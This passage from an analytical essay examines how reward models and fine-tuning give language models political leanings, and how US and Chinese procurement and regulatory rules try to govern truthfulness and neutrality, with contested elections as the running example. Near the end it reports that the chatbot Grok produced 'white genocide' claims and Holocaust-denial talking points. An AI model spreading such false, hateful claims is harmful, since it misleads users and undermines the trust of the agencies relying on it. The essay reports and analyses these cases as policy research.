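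The mathematical experiments are also weak evidence about one-sided error, because their wrong answers are scattered and follow no rule that a model could learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) comes closer to modeling one-sided error by giving the judge separate rates for rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. It cites earlier work in which an imbalance between these errors made a model's answers collapse into a few patterns. But two rates cannot describe a judge who errs only when a particular party loses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that the usual corrections assume independent errors at rates that someone can estimate, so they would not help much either.

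### Whether a lean spreads to ungraded questions

A model trained to rely on one electoral council might rely only on that council. It might also generalize further and treat government claims as usually true, including when it answers questions about protests or press freedom.

Political leanings can also spread during supervised finetuning, another kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on free-market answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. The first copy then moved right and the second moved left on criminal justice and the environment, and to some extent on food and vacations. Their answers to neutral questions, such as whether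 jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

The shift also appeared in multiple-choice tests that needed no AI judge, so the judge's politics cannot explain it. It was much smaller in Google's Gemma 3, but in GPT-4.1, 62 ordinary business questions with a slight slant produced about three quarters of the effect. The researchers suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers and then answers as that person would on other topics. The link between topics can be remote. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support teams from the American coasts or the South made its political answers less settled, and some shifted significantly.

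A forecaster is trained on outcomes, most of them uncontested, which give the model much less to build a political character from than an essay on economics would. But outcome rewards have effects beyond forecasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found that its model became better calibrated on unrelated tests, meaning its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

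A developer could test whether contested answers affect how a model handles other political topics by training two copies that differ only in those answers. One copy would learn answers based on official declarations, and the other would learn answers based on independent evidence. The developer would then compare how the copies answer questions about elections and political topics that neither saw in training. If only a few of the thousands of training questions were contested, the copies might turn out almost identical, so it would make sense to start with a larger share than normal training would include.

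### Reward models trained on plain facts

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on reward models that found a political lean its designers had not expected. The researchers first tested three public reward models built from human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. Because human preferences reflect tone and helpfulness as well as truth, the researchers then trained their own reward models only to tell true statements from false ones.

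The researchers started from three sizes of the language model Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used four datasets. One contained claims about people and places from Wikipedia, another contained science questions, and a third contained questions designed to elicit false answers. The fourth contained 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives a statement of the British Museum's location as a true example and the claim that the Danube is Africa's longest river as a false one.

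The researchers tested the results on 13,855 pairs of political statements matched by topic. In one pair, the left-leaning position is that the law should require paid family leave and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The gap usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that the factual datasets contained political content. They searched for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and found it in about 2% of the questions designed to elicit false answers and under 1% of the other data. They had removed this material before training the 12 models, so it can't explain the result.

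The second explanation was style, since a reward model could learn to give lower scores to both false and right-leaning statements if words such as "not" were common in both. To test this, the researchers trained a simple program using only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean after training on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, the program's lean had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean.

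The 12 cases are less independent than they look, because all the models came from one family. The test also partly depends on how an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents left and right, because it wrote all the political statements. When the researchers checked the statements with a second model, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative. Some pairs also differ in tone, such as one that sets a promise that clean energy will create jobs against a complaint that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that simply gave cheerful sentences higher scores would favor the first. The three-word program could not rule this out if the bias toward cheerful sentences came from Pythia's original training.

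There is also a rival reading, in which some of the left-leaning statements scored higher because the evidence for them was better. A reward model trained on science should prefer an accurate statement about the climate, whichever party likes it, and calling that preference a bias would be a mistake. But the results by topic suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression gives these average gaps for the models trained on facts:

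| Topic | Side with the higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | Left | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left | 0.11 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

The gap is larger for unions and LGBTQ+ rights, where people disagree mostly about values, than for climate change. This suggests that scientific support isn't the main cause, since climate change would then have one of the largest gaps. To settle the matter, researchers would need to score statements that evidence can support separately from statements about what the government should do.

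### What reward models inherit

Fulay and colleagues did not determine the source of the lean. One possible source is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers normally build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so the reward model starts with whatever associations the language model learned.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that reward models take on biases from the language models they are built on. The study compared ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, by using each to score every possible single-word answer to a question. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained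 both on the same preference data. More generally, the Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships.

The researchers then trained reward models from both starting points on identical data. The gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 human comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap with models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

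Inheritance could explain Fulay's result, since statements about museums and rivers would do little to change political associations that Pythia had already learned. But Christian and colleagues have not shown this, because they measured achievement and relationships, not party politics. Other evidence points to later training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three model families before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found the original models near the political center and the chatbots close to strong Democrats. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the goals of this training, such as avoiding harm, correlate with left-leaning principles. That could apply to the reward models built from human preferences, but not to Fulay's factual ones, which had no such goal.

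Pretraining and later training may both contribute. Pretraining could link certain political views with, for example, a careful, educated writing style, and later training could bring out those views by rewarding that style. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the content of their training data, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

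The direction of the lean also depends on the test. Elle compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans, and the models came closest to people from the South with little formal education. This is surprising if the models lean left. One possible reason is that the comparison used the whole spread of each group's answers. A reward model that only weakly favors any answer gives all the answers similar scores, so it resembles groups whose members disagree.

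### Dropping, balancing and stating uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to leave contested items out of training. Fulay and colleagues in effect tried this when they removed political content, and the political lean remained. Dropping items should work better when wrong labels cause the problem, as they would with a forecaster trained on the Venezuelan council's declarations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found that its filters improved accuracy. A model trained on less filtered questions needed three times as much data and computing to do equally well. But the filters also removed poor questions of other kinds, and the comparison did not measure political bias.

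Developers can also balance the annotators politically, since annotators' politics affect some of their labels. If two equal camps always prefer opposite answers, the preference formula gives both answers the same score, so training on a question of fact doesn't favor the true answer. Phan and colleagues' consistency training has a similar limit.

In the closest experiment, Graham and colleagues balanced the content instead of the people. They trained GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers, and it moved to the right. The original model may have been left of center, so balanced answers pulled it rightward, or the answers may have been less balanced than intended. Diluting slanted answers with an equal amount of general-purpose training data worked better, but unevenly. The right-leaning copy remained significantly shifted in only two of ten political categories, while the left-leaning copy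 remained shifted in all ten, at about half the original strength.

Developers can also add corrective comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for reward models that overvalued features such as length and jargon, reducing the average skew by about a tenth. A political lean might be harder to correct because two answers that differ only in their politics are harder to write.

Rewarding stated uncertainty has a better record, though for a different problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier term. If the answer has a probability *p* of matching the key, the expected reward is

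$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to match the key and reporting the probability of a match as its confidence. This discourages bluffing, but the confidence is still only the chance of matching the judge, so the best response in the earlier Venezuelan council example is "Maduro, 96%". The model's stated uncertainty would reveal a dispute only if the model couldn't predict how the judge would settle it.

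### Training on attributed claims

A developer can avoid choosing a winner by training on statements that name their source. "The council declared Maduro the winner" and "the opposition's tally sheets show González ahead" are both true, and people who disagree about the election can accept both.

Some training sets already include information about how questions are resolved. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) collected questions from Polymarket and Kalshi together with their resolution rules. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a question about Ukraine's next prime minister specifies parliament's official announcement as its source. That works well because parliament's vote makes someone prime minister. An electoral council's declaration only reports how people voted and can be wrong, so a model has to learn to tell these two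 kinds of source apart.

It also has to keep the claim attached to the source. The most relevant experiment is in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced famous people's names with random codes and trained a model on statements about who each code stood for. Every statement began with one of two tags, which acted as its source. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data confirmed the statements from one source and contradicted those from the other. The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, with nothing to confirm or contradict them.

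The model absorbed more from the source that had been reliable, which is encouraging because it did so without being told which source was reliable. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. But the model also absorbed some of the unreliable source's statements, even in the first stage, when the same data contradicted them. In one test it did better on statements from a new source than on those from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

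This suggests that attributing a contested election result to its source helps if the training data also contains many claims by that source that someone has checked. A model could learn to discount an electoral council whose past figures had repeatedly failed audits. It would have little basis for doing so if the council's earlier results had been sound, or if nobody had been able to check them.

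A model may adopt a source's claims even when it can identify the source as doubtful. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many invented training documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them changed its beliefs.

A related idea is to label a text's slant instead of its source. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which every training response carries one of four labels, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The hypothesis is that the model will then be more even-handed when asked for an "UNBIASED" answer. No training response has that label, so the model would have to infer its meaning from the other four.

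A model that remembers who made each claim still has to answer when a user asks who won. A useful answer would report both claims and explain which has better evidence, but training on attributed claims alone does not reward that explanation. The model may instead fall back on a general preference for some sources over others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting information in their prompts and found that they favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. In Venezuela, a preference for official sources would favour the council, while sensitivity to repetition would favour whichever side had published its claim more often.

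## Who may choose the judge

Prediction-market traders can read the rules before they bet, but people who ask a chatbot who won an election usually don't know whose account of the result the model learned, and they never agreed to that choice.

### Four claims to the choice

Governments have the most obvious authority to choose the judge, because voters can remove them. American agencies also use language models to help deliver benefits and summarise reports, so the government has to check that the models work. But a government often has a stake in the answer, as Argentina's did when its statistics office understated inflation.

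AI companies can reply that they cannot avoid choosing, since every model has to learn from some data and some people's preferences. They know their systems best, and a company that chooses badly can lose customers to a rival. But AI companies also have reason to pick tests that make their models look good. In addition, many of the firms that sell AI to governments did not build the model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' association as saying such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

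Andy Hall's case for Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, is that independent evaluators have no election to win or model to defend. But evaluators still need income, and Forum AI gets part of its income from AI developers.

The public is affected by the answers. A large panel drawn by lot would contain both political camps in roughly their real proportions, and its members would have no office or product to protect. But they might know nothing about voting machines, so the public has a stronger claim to choose the rules than to decide who won a particular election.

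### What the American rules require

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

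The order covers only what the government buys and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It lets a company satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its ideological judgements, for example by publishing the standing instructions it gives the model.

The details came in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04 from the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

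- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and for scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. It can also ask how the developer has instructed the model to respond when information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". Of these optional requests, the last is the most relevant to contested outcomes.

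The memorandum sets no passing score and does not specify which answers count as correct. A vendor could meet its minimum requirements with documents that most large developers already publish. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves, although an earlier budget office memorandum required independent evaluation of AI purchases. She adds that complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in how they are resolved.

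### When truth and neutrality conflict

Neither text ranks the two principles. The memorandum comes closest, in a footnote saying that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. That is sensible but doesn't address the difficult cases. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock's Manifund proposal criticises the order for not specifying how to measure or reconcile the two aims.

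One reading of the order's general wording avoids most conflicts. The order prohibits manipulation and intentional partisan judgements. A model that reports an accurate vote count does neither, even if the count embarrasses one party.

The order's example makes this reading harder to defend. Its definition of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts carry political judgements, but they also involve factual claims that researchers can test, for example by sending employers matching CVs under different names. If a user asks whether such experiments have found discrimination, the truthful answer is that many have. An official could accept that answer as truth-seeking or reject it as dogma, and the order contains no criterion for deciding which.

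The conflict is sharper in the Department of Energy's contract clause. The clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires that a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This wording covers an answer's effects, regardless of the developer's intent. An accurate statement that Joe Biden won the 2020 election disadvantages the viewpoint that he lost, so the clause, read literally, prohibits that answer even though it also requires the model to answer truthfully.

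Rozado and Tetlock propose a formula that would settle such conflicts in favour of the truth. They measure how strongly a model prefers one side (*V*) and how well it handles evidence (*E*), and define ideological bias as

$$\text{bias} = V(1-E).$$

With *V* = 0.5, a model that handles evidence very well (*E* = 0.9) has a bias of 0.05, while one that handles it poorly (*E* = 0.4) has a bias of 0.30. A preference for one side therefore adds little to the bias score if the model reached it by weighing evidence properly. But calculating *E* requires an answer key, so when the outcome is contested, the formula only replaces a dispute over what counts as neutral with a dispute over who won.

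### What agencies have done since March 2026

The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Energy Department issued its clause on 8 May. The clause requires contractors to test their models for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and to confirm every year that the models still comply. The department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract if it "reasonably determines" that a contractor has broken the clause and the contractor does not fix the problem. The clause does not yet apply to the management and operating contracts that run the department's laboratories.

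The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, took longer and retreated further. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government test a model at any time with its own benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The government did not have to disclose the benchmarks or its methods. If it kept the answer key to a truthfulness test secret, a contractor whose model failed could not have checked whether the model or the key was wrong.

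A revised draft in June removed the reference to DEI. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also required the government to give contractors written notice of a violation and enough information to understand the finding. Companies still objected, and the data-analysis firm Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The government keeps the right to test for unsolicited ideological content and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until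 the contractor fixed the problem.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worries that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse than earlier drafts did, but still leaves some. That seems right. The clause requires much less than the drafts did, but a power to suspend a model without giving a reason can have the same effect as a much stricter rule.

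The Defense Department followed on 23 October with guidance on both principles for its purchasing officials, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Enforcement matters more than this wording, and the early record is not encouraging. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust deniers. A White House official had promised "pretty harsh" consequences for selling the government an untruthful model. Hickok found that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok. Hickok campaigns on this issue. The government's version of Grok may also behave differently from the public one, but outsiders can't check because the government has not published its tests.

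### China's rules on political content

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit false and harmful information, as well as content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require developers to make their training data more truthful, accurate and objective. Like the American order, the measures combine a demand for truth with a political demand.

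The Chinese tests are far more specific. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

The document also sets refusal rates. The provider draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it should answer, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question, and has to give acceptable answers to the ones it should answer.

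Providers can run these tests themselves or hire someone else to, and they submit the results when they register a service. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from China's internet regulator also questioned models directly. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Language models bought by federal agencies | Generative AI offered to the public |
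| Political requirement | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values, no prohibited content |
| Main evidence | Developers' documents and their own tests | Question banks with pass marks and refusal quotas |
| Who decides on a violation | The agency buying the model | The internet regulator |
| Possible penalty | Loss of payment or the contract | An order to correct or suspend the service |

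Under the Chinese rules, the state decides which facts a chatbot may give users in the country. A true statement can fail the test if it falls under a prohibited category, and a provider cannot lawfully offer the public a model that produces it. In the United States, a company that loses a federal contract can still sell the same model to everyone else.

American rules can still affect what the public reads. Soon after the order was issued, the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued that it would promote censorship because agencies would withhold contracts from companies that did not adopt their definition of truth-seeking. Maintaining separate models for the government and the public costs money, so some companies may apply the government's preferences to both. It is unclear how often companies do this, and GSA's softer clause gives them less reason to.

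### Whether neutrality can be approximated

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fully neutral system would have no political bias at all.
2. Its answers depend on its training data, its design and its users, and each of these introduces some bias.
3. People also disagree about what counts as biased, so no answer will seem neutral to everyone.
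4. Full neutrality is therefore out of reach.
5. But neutrality is a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued, and more of it can still protect users from manipulation.
6. Developers should therefore aim for practical approximations.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing a question or presenting several reasonable views, and others to a whole system, such as disclosing its biases. The last relies on people being able to choose among many systems with different leanings.

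People can often tell which of two answers is more neutral without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would be. For example, an account of the Venezuelan election that mentions both the council's figures and the opposition's tally sheets is more neutral than one that leaves out either. This makes it a weaker objection than it seems to say that nobody can measure how close an answer is to neutrality without first knowing what neutrality is.

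A harder problem is that several of the techniques need a judge. If a chatbot presents all "reasonable" views of who won in Venezuela, somebody has to decide whether the electoral council's unsupported total is one of them. Offering many systems avoids that decision, but each camp could then pick a chatbot that confirms its own result. That is tolerable for opinions about taxation, but it would leave a dispute over a vote count unresolved.

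The argument does count against any contract that demands complete neutrality. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told Will that GSA's changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". A contractor can at least promise "reasonable efforts".

### Procedures without verdicts

Hall accepts that the government should set ground rules for the AI it buys, but thinks it should not rule on specific AI answers. His reasons can be set out in four steps:

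1. Governments have a political interest in how AI describes contested events.
2. A government that rules on particular answers can use that power to protect itself.
3. This would amount to state control of information, which the First Amendment exists to prevent.
4. The government should therefore set general standards and leave the verdicts to evaluators independent of both the state and the AI companies.

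He was writing in early 2026, just after the Trump administration cut the AI company Anthropic out of federal contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, justified the decision partly by declaring that the department's AI "will not be woke". The case illustrates how an official who can punish a company for ideology can use that charge in a dispute about something else.

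A defender of the government could reply that a buyer has to judge what it buys. If an agency pays for a truthful model and the model invents court cases, the agency must be able to call the answers false and demand its money back. Hall's position still holds if the agency relies on evidence that the vendor can inspect and challenge, as GSA's June draft partly provided. The case for letting an agency judge alone is much weaker when the question is whether the president lost an election.

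A rule meant to set a procedure can also easily become a verdict. "Acknowledge uncertainty" is a procedure, while calling a particular body of ideas a dogma is a verdict. One rough test is whether officials would accept the same rule if their opponents were applying it. The order's definition of truth-seeking would probably pass, but its list of DEI concepts would not. GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" formally passes only because whoever holds office decides what counts as ideological.

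Independent evaluators do not remove the problem either, because somebody has to hire them. An agency that can replace its evaluator after each contract can keep switching until one agrees with it. Long fixed terms and published verdicts would make this harder. Hall's argument also favours the business he advises, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to reject it.

### Whether balance rewards exaggeration

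Another objection applies to anyone who defines neutrality as balance between camps:

1. A balanced answer lies midway between the camps' positions.
2. Each camp chooses its own position.
3. A camp that moves further from the evidence therefore pulls the balanced answer towards itself.
4. So balance rewards the camp that exaggerates most.

Suppose reliable tally sheets show an incumbent with 30% of the vote. The opposition reports 30% and the government claims 52%, so the midpoint is 41%. If the government raises its claim to 70%, the midpoint rises to 50%. The opposition could bring it back to 41% only by lying too, with a claim of 12%.

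The arithmetic is right, but the first premise defines balance poorly. An evaluator can ask a chatbot to report each camp's claim with its evidence. The government then gains little by exaggerating, because it has no documents to support 70%. Rozado and Tetlock's turnabout tests avoid the objection in the same way, but the mirror-image tests that AI companies use do not.

If the evaluator needs a single number, a median is less affected by exaggerated answers than a midpoint. If 40 opposition supporters on a panel answer 30%, 20 independents answer 31%, and 40 government supporters answer 52%, the median is 31%, and it stays there if all the government supporters switch to 70%. But this works only because the independents' answers are in the middle, so the camps would start fighting over who counts as independent.

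Requiring agreement also removes the reward for exaggerating, because a camp that makes wild claims gets no entry in the answer key instead of a favourable one. But a government that has lost an election may be satisfied with no entry.

### What happened when the public wrote the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles for training it. The participants were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, but they were not a random sample because a survey company recruited them. They proposed rules and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

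The voting software found two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept statements that had support in both. This is a form of bridging, applied to rules instead of facts. The organisers left out statements that divided the groups, including rival ones about whether AI should put the collective good or individual liberty first.

About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity, and one of its principles was to give balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The models did about equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less social bias across nine categories, such as age and disability. The two models showed similar political leanings.

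The experiment shows that ordinary people from different camps can agree on rules that a developer can use, and that following those rules need not make a model less capable. It is weak evidence about disputed facts, because nobody asked the participants which source a chatbot should trust when an electoral council and an opposition publish different results. A rule to "reflect all sides" does not answer that question. Anthropic also kept much of the power over the rules, because it helped choose the participants and edited their statements into a form suitable for training.

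In a more useful experiment for contested outcomes, a panel would choose the source. Before an election, the panel could hear from both sides and decide what would count as evidence of the result, and what a chatbot should answer if officials released figures without supporting documents.

The panel would have to be fairly large. If the population divides evenly between two camps, a random panel of 12 has about a 15% chance of splitting 9 to 3 or worse. For a panel of 100, the chance of a split of 75 to 25 or worse is less than one in a million. Refusals could still unbalance the panel, particularly if one camp distrusts the organisers, so the organisers would need to publish who refused as well as who took part.
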